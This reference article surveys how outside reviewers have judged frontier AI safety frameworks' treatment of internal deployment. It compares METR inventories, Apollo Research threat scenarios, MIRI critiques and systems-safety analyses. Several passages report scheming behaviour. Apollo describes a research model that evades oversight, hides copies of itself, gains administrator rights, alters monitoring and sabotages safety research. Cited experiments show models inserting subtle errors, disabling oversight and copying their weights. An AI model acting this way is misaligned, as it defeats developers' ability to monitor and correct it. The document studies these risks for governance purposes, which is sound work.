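# How Outside Reviewers Have Judged the Coverage of Internal Deployment in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

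## Internal deployment and what a safety framework can say about it

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Many of these companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. From 2024 to 2026, researchers, rating organisations and policy analysts examined these frameworks, and some asked whether a company must do anything under its framework before its employees start using a new model.

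### How internal deployment differs from release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing ...". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same words and adds that internal deployment begins once the system does useful work for the company. A tool that engineers have built but not yet put into operation is still in development.

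The word "exclusively" makes it unclear whether internal deployment includes a stronger or less restricted version of a commercial model that a company gives only to its staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies legally required to report on the risks of internal use, counts the staff version as internal use, along with models that the company has not released. This wider reading is sensible because outsiders cannot judge the staff version from the public one.

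Employees get access to a model before the public does. Stix and colleagues gather from OpenAI's own announcements that the company had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before making it public. The version that employees use may also have fewer safeguards. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but for research they often keep a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request.

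Permissions differ as well. Customers reach a model through a metered interface, whereas an internal system may be able to read and change the company's code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their account of internal permissions is partly speculation, because in April 2025 there was no public evidence of what companies allowed.

Much of the work that internal models do is AI research. Kwon and Casper cite remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI writes about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. A flaw in a model that writes training code could therefore affect later models. Researchers worry in particular about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. One route to loss of control is scheming, in which an AI system covertly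 and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's threat scenarios start with scheming. Neither danger requires a customer or an outside attacker, so safeguards that a company switches on at release may come too late.

Releasing a model also opens it to scrutiny from users who complain, academics who run tests and journalists who ask questions. Internal use brings none of this unless the company chooses to disclose something, so published frameworks are one of the few things an outsider can examine.

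### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer state what level of AI capability its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

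Internal use was part of the idea from the beginning. METR's worked example concerns a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user, "internal or external", could get that help. A developer that could not do so would have to refrain from deploying the model, "including internally". Later frameworks did not have to include the same requirement, and reviewers have since focused in large part on whether they did.

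According to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It credited ARC Evals with the inspiration. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and the coding company Magic in July 2024. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give these dates in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They describe the risks as catastrophic, by which they mean at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic damage, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

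The AI summit in Seoul turned publishing a safety framework from a practice of a few companies into an industry norm. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) came out on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text, which runs to eight paragraphs. Signatories promise to assess risks across the life of a model, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain their safeguards, and in the extreme neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below the thresholds. They also promise to assign responsibilities inside the company and to be open about how they carry out these commitments, except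 where openness would raise risk or give away too much commercial information.

The Seoul commitments have no separate provision for internal deployment. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, promptly criticized the omission and suggested that much of the risk may come from companies using AI internally to develop more AI. The criticism is fair, though the commitments do not exclude internal use either. They define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", which left each signatory free to define it in its own framework.

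Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has entries for the four early adopters and for Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, lists Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek without a published framework. California and the European Union now legally require large developers to have one.

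### How the parts of a framework fit together

The central promise of a safety framework is that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before going further. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold. The company runs evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities, to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company needs safeguards, and someone has to decide whether they are good enough to proceed.

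Anthropic's policy of October 2024, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) excerpts, required stronger safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability had to meet a security standard against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a deployment standard against misuse.

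Model weights can leak as soon as they exist, and the Seoul signatories promised security controls for "unreleased model weights". Frameworks usually require protections against misuse only at deployment. A company may therefore have to guard an unreleased model closely against theft while its framework requires nothing about what its own staff, or the model itself, may do with the access they have.

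OpenAI's first framework raised a similar issue. The company could not deploy a model that still scored "high" for risk after safeguards, but it could continue to develop it. Whether employees could use such a model daily therefore depended on whether that use counted as deployment or development.

The gap can be large. Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence: "Before deployment, we will evaluate each new model and apply our enhanced safeguards to any model that reaches the cyberattack threshold." The company finishes a model in February. On 1 March it gives 2,000 engineers access, with permission to let the model edit code and start training runs. Its evaluators test the model in July and find that it reaches the threshold. The safeguards are ready at the end of August, and the company releases the model to the public on 1 September.

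If "deployment" means release, the company has kept its promise as written, even though a model above the threshold ran inside its systems for six months without the safeguards. If the company had defined deployment to include staff use, the same promise would have required the tests and the safeguards by 1 March. Under the narrow definition, if it had decided in August to keep the model internal, it would never have had to carry out either.

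Vague wording can have a similar effect even where the definition is broad. Stelling and colleagues point to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave a company free to act or not. Such wording already appears in the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promise risk assessments before deployment but promise them before and during training only "as appropriate". The wording is justifiable because nobody knows in advance which tests or safeguards a future model will need, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell afterwards whether the company broke its word.

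### Five coverage points

Reviewers have used very different criteria, or indicators, which are the individual items on which a review scores or describes a framework or a company. An overall grade may be low for reasons that have little to do with internal deployment, or high despite a gap in that area. The following checklist, which is this reference's own, gives readers five points for comparing reviews.

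1. Scope. Does the company define the scope of its framework to include internal deployment? A definition of "deployment" that takes in staff use would do, as would a separate clause on internal models. A passing reference to "internal" testing would not.

2. Timing of assessment. Does the company have to assess a model before internal deployment begins? Here it helps to separate small-scale testing from ordinary use. The Future of Life Institute (2025) does so in its company survey with the term "broad internal deployment", meaning access by many teams for normal use, as opposed to access for the teams developing or testing the model. The survey asks whether outside safety tests took place before or after that moment. A single early test may still not be enough, because internal systems, as Kwon and Casper point out, tend to change continuously and have no release dates to prompt a new one.

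3. Safeguards. Does the company name safeguards for internal deployment? Examples would be limits on which employees can use a model, restrictions on what the model may change, and monitoring of what it does. Protection of the weights against theft does not count by itself.

4. Decision authority. Does the framework make clear who may approve internal deployment and who may stop it? A release normally passes through some formal decision. Staff access can spread from team to team without one.

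5. Disclosure. Does the company promise to tell anyone outside about its internal deployments? Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They also weigh the risks of disclosing it and treat confidential reports to regulators as an alternative to publication.

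Even a "yes" on all five would not show that the company does what it has written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are still few outside checks on compliance, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

### The main reviews, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders have reviewed the frameworks almost since they first appeared. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared company statements with 42 safety practices from a UK government paper. Later reviews have used a handful of methods. METR has compiled inventories of what the frameworks have in common, without scoring them. It started with three companies in the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements* and covered twelve by the 2025 edition (METR, 2025).

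Alaga and colleagues designed a scoring rubric but did not apply it to any company. SaferAI, a French non-profit, did score companies' frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported its first ratings, and its later, larger study, by Stelling and colleagues, also compared successive versions of the same framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade companies on public evidence and survey answers. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition of these grades in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

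Apollo's researchers reasoned from threat scenarios, and Kwon and Casper compared laws. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went beyond documents, because four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report is therefore more relevant to developers' practice than to the wording of their frameworks.

| Date | Reviewer | Method | Companies covered |
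|---|---|---|---|
| August and November 2024 | METR | Inventory | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| September 2024 | Alaga and colleagues | Proposed rubric with 7 criteria and 21 indicators | None |
| March 2025 | METR | Inventory | Twelve developers |
| April 2025 | Stix and colleagues | Threat scenarios, with a review of legal texts | None individually |
| July 2025 | SaferAI, as reported by Semafor | Scored rubric with 65 criteria | Developers with published frameworks |
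| December 2025 | Stelling and colleagues | Scored rubric with 65 weighted criteria; comparison of versions | Twelve developers |
| December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, as announced by Cumming | Expert grades with a company survey | Eight developers |
| January 2026 | Kwon and Casper | Comparison of laws | None |
| February to March 2026 | METR | Assessment of AI agents in use inside companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
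| April 2026 | Charnock and colleagues | Proposed list of disclosures | None |
| April 2026 | *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* | Proposed reporting standard, based on three legal regimes | None |
| July 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Expert grades with a company survey | Nine developers |

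## Inventories of what the frameworks contain

An inventory is the simplest way to review safety frameworks. The reviewer lists elements, quotes what each company has written about each one, and gives no grades. The main example is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which has four editions, dated August 2024, November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025. Because METR quotes at length, the series is also a partial archive of what companies had promised at each date.

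None of the four editions has an element for internal deployment. Companies mention it in some of the quoted passages, but these appear under other headings, so readers have to find them one by one.

### How METR arrived at its list

In August 2024 METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found eight themes that all three shared: the threats covered, the security of model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting development and deployment, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, the timing of evaluations, accountability, and updates to the policy. The November edition kept this list and replaced the excerpts from Anthropic's first policy with excerpts from its October 2024 revision.

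Nine more companies had published frameworks by March 2025, and METR checked whether these contained the elements it had identified earlier. It changed the element on threats to one on capability thresholds and split the element on halting conditions into two, for deployment and development, which brought the total to nine. It also added a table showing which companies' frameworks contained each element. In December 2025, METR kept the nine elements and added extracts from the European Union's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 alongside the company texts.

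This history probably explains why internal deployment is missing from METR's list. METR began by looking for elements that all three frameworks shared, and in August 2024 the excerpts from Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned internal use while those from OpenAI did not. It then compared later frameworks with the same list. Every edition says that evaluations can inform whether it is safe to deploy a model "externally or internally", and METR has argued elsewhere that models can be dangerous before release, so the omission does not mean that METR thought internal deployment unimportant.

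### Three counts that bear on internal deployment

In the December 2025 edition, METR finds weight security measures in 11 of the 12 frameworks, rules on the timing of evaluations in 9, and conditions for halting development in 8. Each could restrain internal deployment, but only indirectly.

Weight security is the most widespread measure in the frameworks, but it is probably the least relevant to internal deployment because it protects against theft. Anthropic lists its own employees among the possible thieves, but an engineer can use a model through an internal tool without access to its weights. METR's March edition quotes Microsoft's promise for high-risk models, which is to limit access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. Other employees could still use those models under this restriction.

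Meta's wording may go further. Meta limits "access" to a core research team for a model at its "high" risk threshold, and to a small number of experts at the "critical" threshold, without specifying that this means access to the weights. Read literally, this is a limit on internal deployment, and one of the strictest in the inventory. METR files the passage under weight security, so anyone who looked only under deployment safeguards would miss it.

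The emphasis on theft matters most for models that can do AI research, because such models are most likely to be used inside the company itself. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds in the November 2024 edition is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. As METR quotes it, a model that reaches this threshold must at minimum meet the security standard against theft, while the corresponding threshold for weapons also requires the deployment standard. Anthropic expects to require a strong case about the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals in the future, which is closer to what worries people about internal deployment, but the framework does not yet require it.

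Conditions for halting development usually concern training rather than internal use. If a model needs stronger security, Anthropic promises to pause the training of equally capable models until that security is in place. This pause does not stop employees from using a model that already exists. Anthropic also says it will delete the weights if nothing else reduces the risk enough, which would end internal use too. Microsoft promises to pause "development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Whether its staff would have to stop using the model depends on what Microsoft means by "deployment."

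METR's own description of halting deployment focuses mostly on misuse by outsiders. It cites the danger that "broad user access enables catastrophic misuse" and the need to keep third parties from exploiting a model's capabilities. A company could fully satisfy that description with a rule about public release alone.

### When the companies promise to test

The timing of evaluations is the framework element most closely related to internal deployment. The nine companies METR counted in December 2025 use very different triggers for evaluations. Anthropic's is based partly on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.

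| Company | What prompts an assessment | Would it reach a model that stays internal? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Yes, though perhaps after staff have begun to use it |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold | Yes, for significant AI agents that are a large advance in capability |
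| Google DeepMind | The first external deployment, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities | Capability tests may follow a training run, but the quoted promise of a risk assessment starts with external deployment |
| Magic | A benchmark score at the end of training; public deployment of a model beyond the coding frontier | In part: the score obliges Magic to set up tests before substantial further development |
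| Naver | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Yes, on the same schedule |
| Meta | A first checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model | Yes |
| G42 | Various points throughout the model's life | Yes, at no fixed moment |
| Microsoft | During and after the main training run, before deployment, and at least every six months | Yes |
| Amazon | During training and before deployment | Yes, during training |

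Most of these companies would therefore test an internal model at some point. None of the nine passages explicitly requires testing before ordinary staff start using the model. OpenAI comes closest, since it counts some internal agents as deployments. It also says it will assess a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before external deployment.

The older editions show how the triggers for evaluations have changed. In August 2024, METR wrote that all three frameworks required evaluations after significant increases in effective compute and at regular intervals. OpenAI promised to test continually, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. These schedules applied whether or not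 the company planned to release the model. By December 2025, the excerpts from both companies tied evaluations to deployment instead. OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes internal agents, so the change may have reduced its coverage only slightly. Google DeepMind's trigger is the first external deployment, which is weaker than a regular testing schedule for a model that never leaves the company.

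A total can also stay the same while the companies counted in it change. The figure for evaluation timing was nine in both March and December 2025, but METR had dropped xAI from the group and added Meta. In March, xAI's draft framework included an intention to run its benchmarks before "public deployment".

### The passages on internal use

Leaving aside rules on who may access the weights, few of the quoted passages mention use inside the company at all.

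| Edition | Frameworks | Elements | Companies quoted on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 3 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| November 2024 | 3 | 8 | Google DeepMind |
| March 2025 | 12 | 9 | Magic, xAI |
| December 2025 | 12 | 9 | Google DeepMind, Magic, OpenAI |

The number of frameworks quadrupled, but the number of companies quoted on internal use rose only from two to three. Passages appeared and disappeared between editions as companies rewrote their policies and METR chose new excerpts.

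The earliest frameworks are surprisingly direct about internal use. In the August 2024 edition, METR quotes a Google DeepMind table of safeguards whose second level includes some protection against inappropriate internal access, such as automatic monitoring and logging of large internal deployments. The third and highest level calls for "highly restricted and monitored internal use". Anthropic's first policy listed "internal usage controls" among the measures against misuse it would adopt at its next safety level.

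Neither company committed to much in these texts. Google DeepMind said the measures in its table "may be applied" and called them illustrative. Anthropic did not describe the controls in the quoted passage, so they could have ranged from a sign-in page to a ban on unsupervised use.

The November edition no longer includes Anthropic's phrase. The excerpt from the company's new policy lists seven criteria for the deployment standard, including tests by experts who try to break the safeguards, monitoring, and a process for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, but internal use is not one of them. The two Google DeepMind passages remain in the November edition but are missing from the March 2025 edition, by which time the company had issued a second framework. The excerpt from that framework sets a rule for release, requiring a governance body to approve the company's safety case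 (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) before "general availability deployment".

In March, two other companies supplied the passages about internal use. Magic wrote that automated detection of misuse "may also apply for internal usage within Magic". This wording is entirely discretionary, since Magic would comply with it whether or not it applied the detection internally.

In its draft framework, xAI said it intended to build adequate safeguards into its model, Grok, "prior to broad internal or external deployment". This sets the same condition for internal deployment as for release and separates broad use from early testing, which few companies did at the time. But it was an intention in a draft, and xAI planned to run its benchmarks only before public deployment, so it might have had to put safeguards in place before running the tests that would show whether they were adequate.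 METR quotes the sentence in a discussion of loss of control, but under deployment safeguards it quotes a different xAI sentence, about "general availability".

The December 2025 edition drops the xAI sentence, keeps Magic's, and adds two passages. Google DeepMind's third framework again refers to "large scale internal deployments". OpenAI's framework covers any AI agent that represents a substantial increase in capability, "including significant agents deployed only internally". OpenAI's is the clearest statement on scope in any of the four editions, because it covers systems that the company never means to release. But OpenAI still decides which agents are significant and which increases are substantial, and the statement might not cover a model that employees use as a chatbot.

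Some of the most explicit language in the December edition comes from California's Senate Bill 53. The section METR quotes requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Google DeepMind, by contrast, promises to assess a model for its first external deployment. METR warns against concluding that a company is breaking the law, since METR may have overlooked a passage, the law may not yet apply, or the company may keep separate compliance documents.

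### What "present" can cover

METR calls its December edition "descriptive, not prescriptive", and it counts a framework as having an element if any of the text fits. The count for halting development rose from seven in March 2025 to eight in December because METR added Nvidia. METR quotes a single sentence, in which Nvidia describes early detection of risks together with "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Nvidia does not say there what would make a pause necessary or who would order one. Anthropic's framework counts the same, though it sets out interim measures, names the two officers who may approve them, and describes what happens if the measures fail.

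A rising count is also weak evidence that companies have improved their frameworks. The passages of Nvidia's document that both the March and December editions quote are identical. METR newly counted Meta for evaluation timing, but both editions quote Meta describing its framework as "the first iteration". In both cases, METR may have read an unchanged text differently.

When a phrase is excerpted in one edition but not the next, the company may have deleted it or METR may have chosen another passage, so its absence from the excerpts doesn't prove that it is absent from the framework. Finding out whether Anthropic dropped its internal controls in October 2024 requires reading the policy itself.

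An inventory shows the frameworks' exact wording and how widely it has spread. Grades alone would not have allowed the comparison of evaluation triggers above. Readers can also use an inventory to apply rules that the reviewer did not. If METR had added internal deployment as a tenth element in December 2025 and counted any mention in its quotations, the total would have been 3 of 12. If it had counted only promises, it would have excluded Magic's statement, which uses "may", leaving two at most. Either figure would have stood out in a table where the other entries include an 11. Because the table omits this element, someone who reads only the table has no reason to check for internal deployment.

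### How far the inventory reaches on the five coverage points

METR's quotations touch on all five points, but very unevenly. Only timing has its own element. Safeguards for internal use appear in scattered passages, and most of these safeguards are optional. Scope is harder to judge because METR does not collect the companies' definitions of "deployment". It quotes OpenAI's clause on internal agents only as part of a list of occasions for testing. Amazon promises not to deploy models above its thresholds without safeguards, but the quotations don't show whether use by staff would count as deployment.

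The passages on decision authority appear under accountability and mostly concern release. At Meta, a leadership team approves a model "for release", and at Cohere, the chief scientist decides whether products are ready for customers. Amazon's senior leaders review safeguards as part of the launch decision. OpenAI's leadership has the final say on deployment, which should include the internal agents that its framework covers. G42 has the broadest wording, with a governance board that oversees "all frontier model operations", but the quoted text does not explicitly give the board power to approve or stop internal use.

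Disclosure follows a similar pattern. Anthropic promises to publish summaries of its assessments when it deploys a model, and OpenAI promises information about "major deployments". METR's December edition quotes two provisions that do not depend on release: Anthropic's commitment to notify a US government body if a model requires more than its baseline protections, and Google DeepMind's aim to inform the authorities when a model that has reached one of its thresholds poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both could apply to a model that only employees have used, although neither includes telling the government how employees are using it.

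## Reviews that start from how harm could occur inside a company

A reviewer can also start from the harm instead of the text, describing step by step how a model that only employees use could cause serious damage, then looking for a passage in the frameworks that would interrupt one of the steps. Suppose a model with hidden aims gets permission to edit training code and corrupts the next model. A promise to test for hidden aims before any engineer gets access could stop this at the start, and a promise that people will check every edit could stop it later. A promise to filter customers' requests would not help, however detailed. This method helps judge whether a passage is relevant, which METR's inventory does not do, but how well it works depends on which paths to harm the reviewer chooses.

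The longest review of this kind is *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research. It covers only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, and only two dangers: an AI system that escapes its developer's control, and a small group that uses such a system to gain power. Both begin with a company using AI to automate its AI research.

### A scheming model that does AI research

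The scheming scenario draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals may all seek resources and avoid being shut down, because these help with almost any goal. If people are likely to interfere, a system also has a reason to hide what it is doing. Stix and colleagues point to experiments in which models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server.

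In the main illustration, a company gives a system the broad mission of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the developers trust it with harder work and more computing power. Ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its goal then slow it down. Each time it quietly gets around one of these obstacles, its success reinforces the behaviour. Over time it may come to seek resources and evade oversight routinely. It could hide copies of itself, gain administrator rights in data centres, sabotage safety research that might expose it, or alter the monitoring. By the time anyone noticed, millions of copies might be at work across the company and its partners.

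Speed makes this harder to catch, and Stix and colleagues offer a rough calculation. They assume that algorithmic efficiency now improves threefold a year, meaning that after a year a developer needs a third of the computing power to train a model to the same performance. If AI researchers raised the yearly factor to nine, the time *t* needed for a threefold gain would follow from 9^*t* = 3, which gives half a year. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, though with exponential growth it only doubles the speed. (Tripling the speed would mean a factor of 27 a year, and a threefold gain in four months.)

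The calculation shows a weakness in fixed testing schedules. Several frameworks commit companies to new tests about every six months, and at the faster pace, as much algorithmic progress as now takes a year could happen between two tests. The calculation assumes the speed-up, so it cannot show that one will happen.

### Power that builds up out of sight

The power scenario does not require a misaligned AI system. A company improves its AI very quickly through better software alone, so outsiders see none of the usual signs of progress, such as new data centres or large chip purchases. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model. They may begin with ordinary company business and gradually start pursuing their own ends. They would normally need many helpers, who might refuse or leave a paper trail, but here the AI does that work. In the extreme case,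 Stix and colleagues describe a coup in a country whose armed forces rely heavily on AI.

This is the more speculative scenario because it requires systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as persuasion and cyber operations. Some versions also require a military that has already handed much of its work to AI. The early steps require only that few people have access to the systems and that nobody outside the company knows.

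The power scenario also shows that a safeguard against one danger can be useless against another. Meta's promise to limit access to a small number of experts would help against theft and perhaps against a scheming model, but it would not help if those experts, or the executives above them, abused the model. Stix and colleagues warn that there is little accountability when only a few people have access.

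### What Apollo found in the companies' frameworks

Stix and colleagues write in their summary that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent", but in their conclusion they state without qualification that there is none. They did not review the frameworks company by company.

The footnotes to their sixth chapter give a more mixed picture. They cite Anthropic's framework, in which the company aimed to ensure safe use by "internal users (i.e., our employees)", promised stronger protection against insiders as it prepared for a higher safety level, and set a capability threshold for autonomous AI research. They also cite OpenAI's clause on internal agents and Google DeepMind's initial approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals.

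METR's excerpts no longer included Anthropic's earlier phrase about internal usage controls, which left open whether the company still addressed employees' use of its models in 2025. The Anthropic passage shows that it did, at least as an aim.

"Absent" is therefore too strong a word for scope, though it is more accurate for the other coverage points. Stix and colleagues cite no company that promised to test for scheming before its staff began using a model, or that named a body to approve such use. They also cite evidence from the researcher Steven Adler suggesting that companies were not monitoring internal use at the time.

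They argue that this would be unusual in other dangerous industries. A laboratory in the United States must register with the health department and submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents before it may possess certain pathogens. A pesticide maker needs a permit to test a product it has not yet registered for sale. The comparison is limited because a regulator can list dangerous pathogens by name, but an AI developer learns what a model can do largely by testing it.

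### Apollo's five recommendations

Apollo proposes a formal approval process for internal deployment. An internal team would test each highly advanced model, set restrictions and report to a board, which would decide whether employees could use the model and for what. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts, who would have fewer conflicts of interest, and suggest that government officials might eventually take the role. They concede that an outside board offers little protection if the company can overrule or dissolve it.

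| Recommendation | What the company would do | Coverage points |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming detection and control | Extend its framework to internal deployment, test for scheming before employees use a model, and match safeguards to the results | Scope, timing, safeguards |
| Internal usage policies | Set out which employees and AI systems may use a model, for what purposes and on what conditions | Safeguards |
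| Oversight frameworks | Give the board the final decision, along with audits and monitoring to enforce it | Decision authority, safeguards |
| Targeted transparency | Share test results, usage policies and a description of the model with selected staff and government agencies | Disclosure |
| Disaster resilience plans | Agree with governments on what to do if the other measures fail | Disclosure in part, since governments would see the company's safety case |

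Some of the suggested safeguards are concrete enough to check, such as capping the share of critical code that an internal system writes on its own, or requiring two people to authorise sensitive uses. A scheming model might pass a test for scheming, so Stix and colleagues expect that companies will also need to assume detection has failed and test whether the safeguards would hold against a model trying to defeat them.

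The proposals are weaker on two points. They describe how the board would approve a model in more detail than how it would withdraw one that staff already rely on. They would also give the general public only an outline of the rules, partly to avoid encouraging a race between companies. Outside reviewers could therefore confirm that a company had a board, but not whether the board had ever refused anything.

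### Why testing before release can come too late

Three months earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made a shorter version of the argument. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while the company only holds or uses it, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing just before release makes sense for products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. METR counted its own past work among the efforts that had focused on testing before release.

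METR asked developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to still test before release. It also asked them to forecast what future models will be able to do and to avoid building any that their safeguards could not handle. It called for better monitoring of internal use, stronger security for model weights, and published policies on how developers decide to scale up and how they handle dangerous capabilities, along with stronger protection for whistleblowers.

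METR's recommendations cover timing, safeguards and disclosure, but barely address who should approve internal use. On disclosure, METR goes further than Apollo by arguing that the public has a right to know what companies are building. Its example is an image generator without safeguards that can produce realistic pictures of any scene. People who know it exists can be suspicious of such pictures, but others may be fooled. METR accepts that a company may need to delay some announcements for security reasons.

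Acharya and Delaney give more attention to outside attackers in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that unreleased models are a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage, including by states. They also say that a future model might, by itself, run rogue copies on the company's servers, leak itself to the outside, or corrupt the development of its successors.

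Security for model weights, the most common safeguard in the frameworks, could help with only one of these three cases. It could hinder a model that tries to leak itself, because the weights would have to leave the company, but a rogue copy on the company's own servers or a corrupted successor would stay inside. Acharya and Delaney direct their recommendations mostly at governments and the industry as a whole, calling for security practices like those in nuclear and biological research and for more government testing of internal systems. Their recommendations are therefore less useful than Apollo's as a list of clauses for a framework to include.

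The institute's later guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, gives a real example of this period. Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

### Missing standards for development

Some critics went further and objected that the frameworks contain too little about building models. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The piece is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose contributors speak only for themselves. The three writers believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but their points about development do not depend on that belief.

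Anthropic's framework had standards for deployment and security but none for training or development, which Collman and colleagues call "a glaring omission". They acknowledge in a footnote that Anthropic discussed monitoring training runs, but only for comparison with a more capable model it had already trained. Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to plan its finances around a possible pause, including a longer delay between training and deployment.

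Collman and colleagues' criticism of Google DeepMind is more relevant to internal use. The company treated the automation of AI research as a misuse risk, in which someone else uses its models to build dangerous AI. Collman and colleagues think the greater danger is that a leading developer automates its own research and creates something that nobody can control. They think the classification reflects a mistaken assumption that a model is under control as long as people only use it internally. Google DeepMind did not state that assumption, and its section on deceptive alignment proposed automated monitoring of a model's reasoning, which could apply inside the company. But Collman and colleagues say the framework had no monitoring plan for training, or for anything short of a "high-stakes deployment".

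The criticism of OpenAI concerned its December 2023 framework, which allowed the company to continue developing a model at the highest risk level if the work was "safety-enhancing" or if OpenAI could reassure itself that the work was safe. OpenAI replaced that text in the same month as the critique. Collman and colleagues also fault xAI's draft for discussing responsible deployment but not responsible development. They do not give xAI credit for its stated intention, which METR quotes, to have safeguards in place before broad internal deployment.

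### How control could erode without scheming

Critics at Apollo and MIRI worry mostly about models that work against their developers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company could lose control of an ordinary coding agent. In its definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt an agent's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. This definition is wider than Apollo's scenario implies, since the agent need not be pursuing any goal of its own.

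The reviewers had no access to any company, so they used public documents to model a generic developer. They assumed that it monitored its agents, restricted what the agents could run, and had people review code. This probably makes most companies look safer than they are, because it combines safeguards that different developers have described. The reviewers then applied three methods from engineering fields such as aviation, where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed.

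Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to examine the published frameworks as an early design, checking who operates each control and how that person learns whether it is working. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Public documents described monitoring and code review in some detail but did not name anyone responsible for keeping the agent's access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls, or reporting incidents to the regulator. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may well have people in these roles.

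They also found that a named officer could allow temporary internal deployment before a full audit, and that nobody had the matching power to narrow a deployment. However, their own list of controls gives the same officer decisions that include restricting the scope of deployment. The documents do not specify who would pull back a model already in use, or on what signal, and Apollo's proposed board is also least developed on this point.

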